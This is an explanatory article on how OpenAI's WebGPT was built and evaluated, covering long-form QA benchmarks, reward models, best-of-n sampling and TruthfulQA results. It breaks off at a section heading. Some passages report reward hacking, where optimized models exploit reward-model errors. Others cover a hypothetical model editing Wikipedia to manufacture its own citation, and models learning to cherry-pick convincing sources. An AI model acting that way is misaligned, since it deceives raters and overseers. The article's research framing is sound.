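# WebGPT and web-browsing question answering trained on human preferences: how the systems were built and why they are hard to compare

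## Long-form questions, web search and human preference

Long-form question answering means answering an open question with a paragraph or more of text, where many different answers can be good. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) describes a version of the language model GPT-3 that searches the web, quotes passages from the pages it opens and writes an answer with references. OpenAI trained it on recordings of people doing the same task and on people's judgments of which of two answers was better. Similar later systems include commercial answer engines and "deep research" agents, which search and read over many steps before writing a long cited report.

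These systems are hard to evaluate and compare. Part of the difficulty comes from the questions themselves and predates WebGPT.

### An open question and its many answers

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large dataset for long-form question answering, using the example "How do jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" The paper includes a 327-word human answer, which explains that jellyfish have a rough nervous system and innate behaviours, then discusses their short lives and watery bodies. An equally good answer could cover only the ring of nerve cells around the animal's bell. A trivia question, by contrast, usually has an answer of a word or two, which a program can check by matching strings.

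The dataset takes its name from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for explanations in simple language. Fan and colleagues collected 272,000 threads posted up to July 2018 in which both the question and at least one reply had a net score of at least two votes. The reply with the most votes became the reference answer, which was used to judge a program's answer. These reference answers average about 130 words.

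Votes are a rough guide to answer quality. Fan and colleagues read 500 sampled question-answer pairs and judged that 94.5% of the reference answers fully addressed the question. But in 63% of threads, at least one other reply also met the vote threshold, so forum readers had often approved of several answers even though the dataset treats only one as the reference.

For each question, the researchers also gathered 100 web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and condensed them into a supporting document of about 850 words. About 65% of these documents contained a complete answer. The 2019 models made poor use of them. Raters preferred the Reddit answer to each trained model's output in at least 85.5% of comparisons.

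ELI5 was still in use in 2025, when *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* drew 10,444 training questions and 1,056 test questions from it.

### Why counting shared words fails

The easy way to score a long answer is to count the words it shares with a reference answer, as the ROUGE scores common in summarization research do. The ROUGE-L variant is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. An answer loses credit for using "nerve net" where the reference has "rough nervous system", and a false answer gets credit for using the same nouns as the reference.

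Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) showed how badly this can go wrong in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. They built a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard, then questioned their own result. Its retriever picked seven passages from Wikipedia, and its generator wrote an answer from the question and those passages. They scored the system on the leaderboard's validation questions alongside human answers, two earlier retrieval systems (RAG and BART + DPR) and some deliberately silly baselines.

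| What was scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| The longest human answer, against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| A random answer from the training set | 16.2 |
| RAG | 16.1 |

Pasting the question five times scores higher on ROUGE-L than both earlier systems and nearly as high as a human answer. The new system scores higher than the human answer. But when Krishna and colleagues showed people the two side by side, 68% of the ratings favored the human answer, 14% favored the system's, and 18% were ties. Part of the system's score comes from the length of its answers, since cutting them to their first tenth lowered ROUGE-L from 24.4 to 17.4.

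The dataset's training and validation questions also overlapped. Fan and colleagues had tried to keep the test questions unlike the training questions by comparing their wording, but a paraphrase can share few words with the original. Krishna and colleagues had crowdworkers compare 300 validation questions with the seven nearest training questions for each. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and all of them had a training question on a similar topic. A system could therefore do well by memorizing training answers. Returning the longest answer attached to the seven nearest training questions scored 21.1, again ahead of RAG and BART + DPR.

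When Krishna and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random Wikipedia passages as their system generated answers, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. Human raters showed only a small preference: 40% of ratings favored answers written from the retrieved passages, 33% favored answers written from random ones, and the rest were ties. In a variant that sampled words more freely, answers written from random passages were slightly ahead, 37% to 31%. A system with a working search component can therefore display the passages it found but barely use them in its answers.

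This result means that someone has to check, for each system, whether the answer depends on the sources. It does not mean that retrieval is useless in general, because it comes from one fairly small model tested on a dataset where memory helped.

Nakano and colleagues later summarized this work by saying that people preferred the best model's answers to the reference answers 23% of the time. This preference rate, the share of comparisons a system wins against a stated opponent, follows from the ratings above if each tie counts as half a win (14% plus half of 18%). Excluding ties gives about 17%. The 203 ratings came from volunteers, most of them computer science graduate students, who told the researchers that they often did not know the topics well enough to judge correctness.

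Experts can help judge long-form answers, but they also disagree with one another. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired specialists in seven fields, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair of answers. In fields with several experts, agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to differences in preference as much as to error, since experts may differ on whether completeness or ease of reading matters more. They also tested 12 automatic metrics, and none reliably matched the experts' overall preferences.

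Evaluation methods have been slow to change. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) still describes most evaluations as relying on matching strings or short word sequences. Researchers who test the metrics themselves rely on human judgment. For *LFQA-E* (2024), a benchmark for testing metrics, annotators choose the better of two answers or declare a tie.

### From comparisons to a reward model

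If human preference is the best available measure of an answer's quality, it makes sense to train on it. People are too slow to judge every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. The version used in WebGPT comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to summaries of Reddit posts.

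Their raters saw a post and two summaries and picked the better one. The reward model reads the post and one summary and puts out a single number, r. To predict which of two summaries, A or B, a rater will choose, one subtracts their scores and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

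If two summaries have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A 1-point lead raises a summary's chance to about 73%, and a 2-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the model to assign high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.31 if the chosen summary was 1 point ahead and 1.31 if it was 1 point behind.

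The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of them, so raw scores from different developers' reward models can't be compared. The method also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If A scores one point higher than B, and B one point higher than C, then raters must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real raters weigh accuracy and readability differently, so their preferences may not follow this pattern.

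A developer can use the finished reward model in two main ways. Reinforcement learning trains the writing model to produce text that scores higher, using the score as the reward. In best-of-n, also called rejection sampling, the writing model produces n answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, with no further training. Using reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose summaries people preferred to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model about ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

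The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a model trained to write summaries that score well can exploit the difference. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized lightly against an early reward model, the summaries improved. As they optimized further, people liked the summaries less and less, until the reward model's predictions were the opposite of human preference. Their later reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

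### Truthful and informative

Because an answer can please a rater and still be false, WebGPT's developers measured truthfulness separately, using TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 short questions, in 38 categories, invite popular mistakes. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that people write so often that training a model to imitate their text can teach it to repeat the answer. A model that searches the web can encounter the same superstition there.

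The test measures whether answers are truthful and whether they are informative. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false about the real world, whether or not it cites a source. It is informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. A model that answered "I have no comment" to all 817 questions would score 100% for truth but be of little use, so the share of answers that are both truthful and informative matters more.

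GPT-3's answers can be truthful without being informative. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the largest model gave truthful answers 20% of the time and answers that were both truthful and informative 18% of the time. A prompt telling it to avoid common myths, and to decline to answer unless certain, raised the first figure to 58% but the second only to 21%.

The human baseline was 94% truthful and 87% both truthful and informative, though it comes from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Lin and colleagues scored the answers themselves, without seeing which model had written each one, and estimated that other people would dispute 2% to 6% of their verdicts. They also note that the test does not cover long-form writing, so a good score is weak evidence that a model's longer answers are truthful.

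### What outsiders can get hold of

Anyone who wants to check a developer's figures needs something to check them with. What outsiders can do depends on which of these the developer provides:

- Published outputs only. The developer posts a fixed set of answers, as OpenAI did with its online viewer for WebGPT. Outsiders can judge the answers afresh and compare them with their references, but they cannot ask a new question.
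- Use through a product or an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's machines. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way. New questions are possible, but the developer decides which version answers them and can change or withdraw it.
- Released data. Stiennon and colleagues published 64,832 comparisons, enough for others to train reward models of their own. Such data cannot show how the finished system would handle a fresh question.
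- Released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders can run a fixed version as often as they like and tamper with what it reads, which makes the random-passage test possible.
- A full training recipe, with the data, code, settings and search component that someone would need to train the system again.

These do not form a strict ranking, since a developer may publish data but keep the weights private. A system counts as closed here if outsiders cannot obtain its weights, training data or search tools, even if thousands of people use it every day.

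Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make its results reproducible if it queries a live search engine, because the search may return different pages next month and lead to a different answer. Fan and colleagues released their pretrained models along with the identifiers of the 100 archived pages behind each question, so later researchers can start from the same text.

Krishna and colleagues suspected that their system's long answers had improved its leaderboard ranking. They wanted to compare answer lengths with rival systems, but the leaderboard provided only the rivals' scores, not their answers. They instead used examples from a public demo of a related model, which averaged 59 words, compared with 187 for their own system.

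## How WebGPT browses, cites and learns from preferences

Outsiders cannot run WebGPT, but Nakano and colleagues described its browser, data and training in enough detail for readers to follow a question from the first search to the finished answer. Jacob Hilton, one of the developers, spent the first half of 2022 working on a chat version of WebGPT that eventually became ChatGPT, according to *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, an interview article by the science writer Chris Patrick.

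### One episode in the browser

An episode is one complete attempt at a question. In the browsing phase the model searches the web and saves quotations, and in the answering phase it writes an answer from them. Earlier systems such as RAG used a trained retriever to find relevant passages. Nakano and colleagues instead used Microsoft's Bing search engine, which already indexed a large number of up-to-date pages. The model's remaining task was to answer questions using a search engine, which people do well and can demonstrate.

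GPT-3 reads and writes only text, so the researchers built a browser that converts web pages to text. At each step the model receives a written summary of the browser's state and has to reply with a command. Nakano and colleagues give an example that starts from the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" After four actions, the summary contains:

- the question
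- the one passage quoted so far, from a bird-watching site, about crows giving gifts to humans
- the past actions: a search, a click, a quote and a step back
- the title of the current page (a list of search results) and the scroll position
- the visible text of that page, with a number on each link
- the number of actions left, which is 96

The model can use only these commands:

| Command | Effect |
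|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens the page with that link number |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text occurs |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the current page as a reference |
| Scroll up or down | Moves one, two or three steps |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answering phase |
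| End: Nonsense, or End: Controversial | Stops without writing an answer |

Any other text counts as an invalid action, which has no effect but still uses up one of the remaining actions.

After each command, the software builds a new summary, and the model starts again from that text with no other memory of earlier steps. If the model leaves a page without quoting from it, the model loses the page's contents and keeps only a line in the list of past actions.

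The model therefore quotes passages both to take notes and to collect references. It writes out a passage, or only the beginning and end of one, and the software looks for those words on the current page, ignoring capitalization and spacing. If the software finds them, it saves the passage with the page's title and domain name. This check prevents the model from adding an invented passage to its references, but the model can still misread a real one when it writes the answer.

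Browsing stops when the model issues an End command, when it reaches the maximum number of actions (100 in OpenAI's evaluations), or when its references reach a maximum total length. If the model has saved at least one reference and has not ended the episode by marking the question as nonsense or controversial, it is then shown the question and the numbered quotations, and writes the answer from those without seeing the full pages again.

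In one published example, OpenAI's best model collected five quotations from three web pages to answer a randomly chosen test question about why some words count as "bad". The answer cites only two of the quotations, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page, and follows their wording closely. The references are real and relevant, but a reader who saw all five listed might think the answer drew on more sources than it did.

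### Keeping the model from copying, and from acting

Most of the questions came from ELI5, and people had already answered them on Reddit. A model with a search engine could find those answers. The browser therefore removes all search results and links to Reddit and to Quora, a question-and-answer site. It also blocks any page that shares a run of ten words (a 10-gram) with the question or the reference answer, and shows an error message instead.

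This catches copies but not paraphrases. It would miss a blog post that retold the top Reddit answer in new words, much as the word-matching used to split the ELI5 dataset had missed paraphrased questions.

The browser also limits what the model can do to the web. The model can send queries to Bing and follow existing links, but it can't fill in forms. As an example of the risk, Nakano and colleagues described a model that edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself. They thought reinforcement learning would probably strengthen such behavior if the model ever happened to try it. They judged the risk from WebGPT very low, but argued that developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving them web access, even during training.

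The original set-up can no longer be rerun because it relied on Bing, and Microsoft retired its public Bing Search APIs on August 11, 2025. Even someone who had WebGPT's weights would have to connect the model to a different search service, and would get different pages.

### The people behind the data

GPT-3 had not been trained on this browser or the format of its commands, so OpenAI paid people to answer questions with the browser and recorded what they did. These demonstrators used a graphical version with nearly the same information and commands as the model's text version. One difference was that it did not list past actions, since people can remember what they have just done.

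The contractors produced 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons. The questions came from ELI5 for 92% of the demonstrations and 98% of the comparisons. The rest were mainly trivia questions, school science questions and questions written by people trying out the model.

A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10. At those rates the demonstrations took around 1,550 hours of work and the comparisons around 3,600.

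OpenAI hired 10 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and 46 through the data company Surge AI. The Upwork contractors provided about a quarter of the data. Most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. They first completed a paid trial of a few hours, and OpenAI paid them by the hour, which gave them less reason to rush. Five contractors provided about half the data, so the predictions of "human preference" by WebGPT's reward model depend heavily on the habits and standards of a very small group.

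### Seven steps to one rating

Hilton told Patrick that it is hard to tell whether a model's bare answer is true, and that people who can't tell can't give the model useful feedback. References make the job easier. A rater can compare a claim with a quoted passage, which takes less expertise than researching the claim from scratch. For each comparison, contractors followed this procedure:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
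2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy each reference is, if the answer relies on it.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well it is supported and how relevant it is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of what they contain, and coherence.
7. Give a final rating of which answer is more useful overall.

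Contractors chose a final rating from five options, ranging from "A much better" to "B much better". They could use their judgment, but the instructions ranked the criteria by importance. Unsupported information mattered most, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then additional helpful information, then coherence and citation errors. The amount of irrelevant material usually mattered least.

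A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to do their own research, so a false claim could pass if a trustworthy-looking page contained it.

Despite this detail, OpenAI trained the reward model only on the final rating. It merged "much better" with "better", leaving three outcomes: A wins, B wins or a tie. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, the steps before the final rating were optional in 90% of comparisons. Those steps may have made raters more careful, but the reward model's training data did not identify which claim made an answer lose.

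Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, and with OpenAI's researchers 74% of the time. If one person chose a tie and the other did not, that counted as half an agreement, so people answering at random would score around 50%. Educated, paid raters still disagreed often after ten minutes of structured checking.

In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn (2024) called the procedure by far the most in-depth method of human evaluation found during a summer research fellowship. But trying it as an outsider produced many ambiguous cases and misleading final ratings. Dunn gives examples rather than an error rate, so it is hard to say how common these problems were among trained contractors.

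Among other things, Dunn objected that "common knowledge" varies a lot from person to person. Dunn designed stricter procedures without that category, then tried to fool them. The strictest required several reputable sources, plus another that the rater had to find. It still accepted the claim that scientists have conclusively shown that precognition (paranormal foreknowledge) exists, because reference works, a news article and books by academics all seemed to support it. The example was hand-picked to trick the procedure, but it shows that a claim can pass a check against several sources and still be false.

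OpenAI acknowledged making difficult judgment calls about which sources are reliable and which claims are too obvious to need support. It also expected a more serious problem with stronger models. If training rewards references that raters find convincing, such a model can learn to pick convincing sources and leave out the rest of the evidence.

### From demonstrations to a trained model

Nakano and colleagues started with GPT-3 models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They used separate sets of questions for behavior cloning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning.

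The first step, behavior cloning, was to train GPT-3 to reproduce the recorded actions. Each step in a demonstration gives one training example, with the browser summary as the input and the person's next command as the correct output. The resulting model can browse and write cited answers.

Nakano and colleagues used reward model scores to decide when to stop training the cloned model. Training usually stops when a model gets worse at predicting held-out demonstrations, but they found that the answers' scores usually kept improving beyond that point. This stopping rule and a better sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, closed much of the gap they had first seen between the cloned and reinforcement-learned models. Without this tuning, they would have overestimated the benefit of reinforcement learning.

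**The reward model.** To build this, the researchers took the cloned model, removed the final layer that produces words, and trained it to output a single score for a question, an answer and its references. The score works as it did for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. Ties count as a 50% preference, so for a tied pair with a score difference of d, the penalty in training is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

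which is smallest when d = 0. A tie thus pulls the two scores together.

The researchers used about 16,000 comparisons to train the final reward models and the other 5,500 for evaluation. The compared answers came from an ad hoc mix of models, because the researchers had collected many of the comparisons to test earlier versions and did not want to waste them.

In the reinforcement learning step, the cloned model runs complete episodes, and the reward model scores each final answer. The cloned model therefore gets only one score for a whole chain of searches, clicks and quotes. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes the actions in better-than-expected episodes more likely, while limiting how much the model changes in each update.

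To discourage it from exploiting flaws in the reward model, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the cloned model:

episode reward = r(answer) − 0.02 × Σ log [p_new(token) / p_cloned(token)]

The sum covers every token, or word fragment, the model writes. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the new model has moved from the cloned one. If the new model is twice as likely as the cloned one to write a particular token, that token adds 0.69 nats to the sum and lowers the reward by about 0.014 points.

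The researchers stopped training the 175B model at a KL divergence of about 12 nats per episode, where the penalty is roughly a quarter of a point. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that if one keeps sampling until an output falls into a chosen set, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that set's original probability. A divergence of 12 nats is thus like sampling from the cloned model until it produces a kind of episode that appears about once in 160,000 tries.

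Browsing is slow, so after each episode the researchers had the model write 15 more answers from the same references and scored those too. This roughly halved the number of episodes they needed.

WebGPT tested best-of-n with 4, 16 and 64 answers per question. The method requires no extra compute to train the model, but it increases the compute needed to answer each question. At 100 actions per episode, best-of-64 takes up to 6,400 browsing actions to produce one answer.

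### Why best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning

In separate comparisons with the plain cloned model, raters preferred the 175B best-of-64 model 68% of the time and the reinforcement-learned model 58% of the time. If preferences follow the reward model's formula, these rates correspond to leads of 0.75 and 0.32 points over the cloned model, so best-of-64 should beat the reinforcement-learned model about 61% of the time.

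With best-of-64, raters also preferred the system's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally raise that rate above 50%.

Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons for the gap. The simplest is that 64 attempts use far more computation than one. The web is also unpredictable, and a model that makes many attempts can recover from a bad search by visiting more sites and letting the reward model choose among the finished answers. The reward model may also have been harder for best-of-n to exploit, since most of its training answers came from cloned and best-of-n models. Finally, best-of-n has almost no settings to tune, unlike reinforcement learning.

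The first two reasons concern what the system does when it answers a question, and the other two concern training. The 68% and 58% figures can't separate their effects. The comparison also doesn't hold computation equal, because the reinforcement-learned model answers with a single episode. Nakano and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning was somewhat useful when computation at answering time is limited.

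Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n added little. When both models used best-of-n, raters no longer clearly preferred the one trained with reinforcement learning. Both methods optimize the same reward model's score, so they may run into the same flaws in that model. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's output less varied, so best-of-n has fewer different answers to choose from.

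Hilton later studied the question more systematically with Gao and Schulman in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Buying enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimized against the smaller models, and used the gold model's score to check whether the answers had really improved.

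They found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. For best-of-n the divergence has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 this gives about 3.2 nats, compared with the 12 or so that WebGPT's 175B model moved under reinforcement learning. Best-of-n can only choose among answers the model already writes, so it stays close to the original model. Reaching even 10 nats would take an n of about 60,000. But Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods, because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

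"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when compared by the score being optimized, and that reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. WebGPT's result therefore may not hold as a general ranking of the two methods. The test involved no web browsing, though, so it doesn't show how much best-of-64 gained from visiting more sites.

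They also found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model, though they thought this might depend on the exact settings. WebGPT's developers used both a penalty and early stopping, so the penalty may have added little beyond early stopping.

### What more data, parameters and samples bought

Human evaluations were expensive and noisy, so Nakano and colleagues measured most scaling trends with a "validation" reward model, a second 175B reward model trained on a separate part of the comparison data. Its scores predicted human preferences well, except for models trained with reinforcement learning.

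| What they doubled | Effect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Answers score 0.13 points higher |
| Parameters in the answering model | Answers score 0.09 points higher |
| Comparisons | Reward model accuracy rises by 1.8 percentage points |
| Parameters in the reward model | Reward model accuracy rises by 0.4 percentage points |

A gain of 0.13 points means winning about 53% of comparisons against the earlier version. If each doubling of the demonstrations kept adding that much, matching the 0.75-point gain from best-of-64 would take nearly six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations. The researchers tested only between one eighth and all of their data, so this is a long extrapolation, but it shows why they found best-of-n attractive.

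Adding comparisons improved the reward model over four times as much as adding parameters did, but doubling the 16,000 training comparisons would take raters about 2,700 hours.

The researchers also studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation per question between using a larger model and sampling more answers. Some best-of-n sampling was nearly always worthwhile, but a very large n was not. The efficient combinations were best-of-4 for the 760M model, best-of-16 for the 13B model and best-of-64 for the 175B model. OpenAI used these three WebGPT models in its main evaluation.

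### Estimating best-of-n from one pool of answers

To choose n, a developer needs to know how good the winning answer will be for many values of n. The obvious but wasteful method is to sample n answers, let the training reward model pick one, score that one with the validation reward model, and repeat. For n = 64, each score takes 64 browsing episodes, and the method does not reuse them for n = 32.

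Nakano and colleagues instead sample one pool of N answers, where N is at least n, and consider every group of n answers from the pool. Each group is a fair example of what best-of-n might choose from, so the average validation score of the groups' winners is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average over many pools.

There is no need to go through the groups one by one. Sort the answers by their training score, from S₁ (lowest) to S_N (highest). Answer Sᵢ wins a group only if it is in the group and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are i − 1 answers below it, so the number of groups it wins is C(i − 1, n − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Dividing by the total number of groups, C(N, n), gives its weight:

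estimate = Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × R_val(Sᵢ), summed from i = n to N

Suppose four answers, listed from lowest to highest training score, have validation scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7. The training reward model ranks the 0.7 answer first, but the validation reward model scores the 0.9 answer higher.

For n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The lowest-ranked answer wins none of them. The second wins one pair, the third wins two and the fourth wins three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The estimate is

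(1/6 × 0.4) + (2/6 × 0.9) + (3/6 × 0.7) = 0.717

The plain mean of the four scores, which is the estimate for n = 1, is 0.525. Choosing the better of two answers is therefore worth about 0.19 points here. The same four answers also give estimates for larger n:

| n | Weights, from lowest to highest training score | Estimated validation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.717 |
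| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.700 |

The estimate rises up to n = 3 and then falls. With all four answers available, the training reward model always selects the one it scores highest, which the validation model scores second highest.

### Why the estimate needs a second reward model

The score would not have fallen if the training reward model had been used both to select the answers and to evaluate them. The highest of four scores can never be lower than the highest of any three of them, so the selected answer's training score rises with n whether or not the answers get better. Part of that rise comes from the reward model's errors, since an answer can rank first because it is overrated, and a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that is badly overrated. A second model, trained on different comparisons, is less likely to overrate the same answer.

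For WebGPT, the validation model's estimates matched human preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected the estimates to become too optimistic for much larger n, because a wide enough search will find answers that both models overrate. The two models also learned from the same pool of contractors. If those contractors tended to overrate, say, a confident tone, both reward models would learn to overrate it too, and neither could reveal the problem.

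Gao and colleagues used the same estimator to trace how the gold score changes as n grows. For best-of-n, they found that it follows a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β how much the reward model's errors worsen them. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held for values up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparison data both raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. WebGPT's 16,000 comparisons are well above the minimum in that setting.

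The gold standard in that study was itself a model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used real right and wrong answers instead, testing best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 problems. For all three language models tested, the reward model's score kept rising as n increased, while the share of correct answers rose to a peak and then fell.

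Their method extends subset counting to pools with repeated responses. For each distinct response, let E be the number of responses in the pool that score the same or lower, and L the number that score lower. Its weight is [C(E, n) − C(L, n)] / C(N, n). Without repeats, E is i and L is i − 1, and the formula reduces to the WebGPT weights.

People without access to the model's weights or the probabilities it assigns to its words can also use the method, because it works with responses sampled through an API and needs only one response per question with a known true reward. To choose n cautiously, Schweisthal and colleagues use best-of-n only if the lower end of the estimated improvement is above zero, and otherwise keep a single response.

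*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which using several reward models together reduced the exploitation of reward model errors but didn't eliminate it. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, studied the problem using win rates, the kind of measure OpenAI reported for WebGPT. They found that ordinary best-of-n remains open to such exploitation, and proposed a variant that they prove is not. The proof covers errors in predicting the chosen measure of preference, but a preferred answer can still be false.

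Nakano and colleagues also suggested using reinforcement learning to train a model specifically to do well under best-of-n. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) did this at Google DeepMind for tasks with checkable answers, in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. Their training rewards a set of k attempts for its best member. It uses the same weights as WebGPT's estimator, except that one reward both ranks and scores the attempts. *Rank-Conditioned Sample Reuse for the Plackett–Luce Best-of-K Objective* (2026) credits those weights to the 2025 paper, though they had appeared four years earlier in an appendix to the WebGPT paper.

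On the MATH benchmark, training Google's Gemma 2 9B model for the best of eight attempts raised its success rate with eight attempts from 37.1% to 42.6% but slightly lowered its single-attempt success rate, from 22.2% to 20.7%. Walder and Karkhanis could use the same reward to train the model and measure its improvement because a program can check a math answer. Cited answers to ELI5 questions can't be checked this way, so a developer who trained WebGPT for the best of several attempts would still need a separate judge to find out whether its answers had improved.

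## What OpenAI's own evaluation of WebGPT measured, and what was released

OpenAI returned to human judges for its main results, which cover the three WebGPT models that Nakano and colleagues had chosen as the most compute-efficient. The headline figures are all for the largest, the 175B best-of-64 model, but each comes from a different set-up.

| Result | Opponent or test | Judges | Conditions |
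|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred 56% of the time | Answers that OpenAI's demonstrators wrote with the same browser | Contractors following the seven-step procedure | References shown, detailed criteria |
| Preferred 69% of the time | The top-voted Reddit answer | New contractors | Citations and references removed, short instructions |
| 75% truthful, 54% truthful and informative | TruthfulQA | People for WebGPT, an automatic metric for GPT-3 | WebGPT's answers cut to 50 tokens |

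Both preference rates use questions from the ELI5 test set and count a tie as half a win. The paper's error bars show one standard error, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide.

The Reddit comparison needed its own rules because Reddit answers rarely cite anything, so a rater who saw references would know which answer came from the model. The researchers also worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary readers want, so they hired people unfamiliar with them and asked which answer was more accurate, easier to follow, and more helpful to the person asking. Raters had to look up any claim that wasn't obvious to them, but not to open links in the answers. Answers counted as accurate if they had been right at any point in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable answers to a question about the current US president.

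Nakano and colleagues compare WebGPT's 69% preference rate with the 23% for Krishna and colleagues' best model, which was also compared with Reddit answers. The 46-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of WebGPT's method alone, because the two groups of raters had different instructions and WebGPT used far more computation.

### What the TruthfulQA scores include

TruthfulQA is designed for short answers and WebGPT writes long ones, so the researchers kept only the first 50 tokens of each answer and then deleted any unfinished sentence at the end. This accidentally left 74 answers empty, about 3% of the three models' combined total. An empty answer counts as truthful but uninformative.

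The cut may have hurt WebGPT's results on more than those 74 answers. WebGPT's published ELI5 answer on "bad" words begins by stating that people learn to avoid certain words, then repeats the question. Those two sentences take up about 40 tokens, and the cut would remove the third, where the actual answer starts. If WebGPT opened many TruthfulQA answers this way, its 54% understates how informative the full answers were. Its truthfulness score could also be too high, since the cut would remove false claims that came later in an answer.

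The different scoring methods for WebGPT and GPT-3 are unlikely to explain the gap between their results. Nakano and colleagues used the automatic metric for GPT-3 because it closely matches human judgments of that family of models. They used human scoring for WebGPT because its answers are very different from those the metric was trained on. When Lin and colleagues scored the largest GPT-3 model by hand, even with the prompt that warned against myths, only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 54% for WebGPT.

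With that prompt, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. WebGPT almost always gave a substantive answer, sometimes by quoting a very bad source. When asked whether a wish made in a dream will come true, for example, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. WebGPT scored well below Lin and colleagues' human baseline on both measures.

Besides repeating popular misconceptions, a model can make its own mistakes, such as misstating what a source says. Nakano and colleagues thought WebGPT made fewer of these mistakes than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because labelers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. That difficulty also matters for the preference rates, which depend on labelers noticing errors.

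The researchers also tested WebGPT without human judges on TriviaQA, whose questions have short answers that a program can match exactly. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to extract a short answer from the text written by the plain cloned 175B model, and it got 69.5% right, compared with 58.7% for GPT-3 fine-tuned without WebGPT's text. On questions that overlapped with neither the questions nor the answers in the training set, the scores were 52.4% and 39.0%. Searching clearly helped with facts, though UnitedQA, a specialized trivia system, scored 70.5% overall with much less computation.

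### Which comparison deserves more weight

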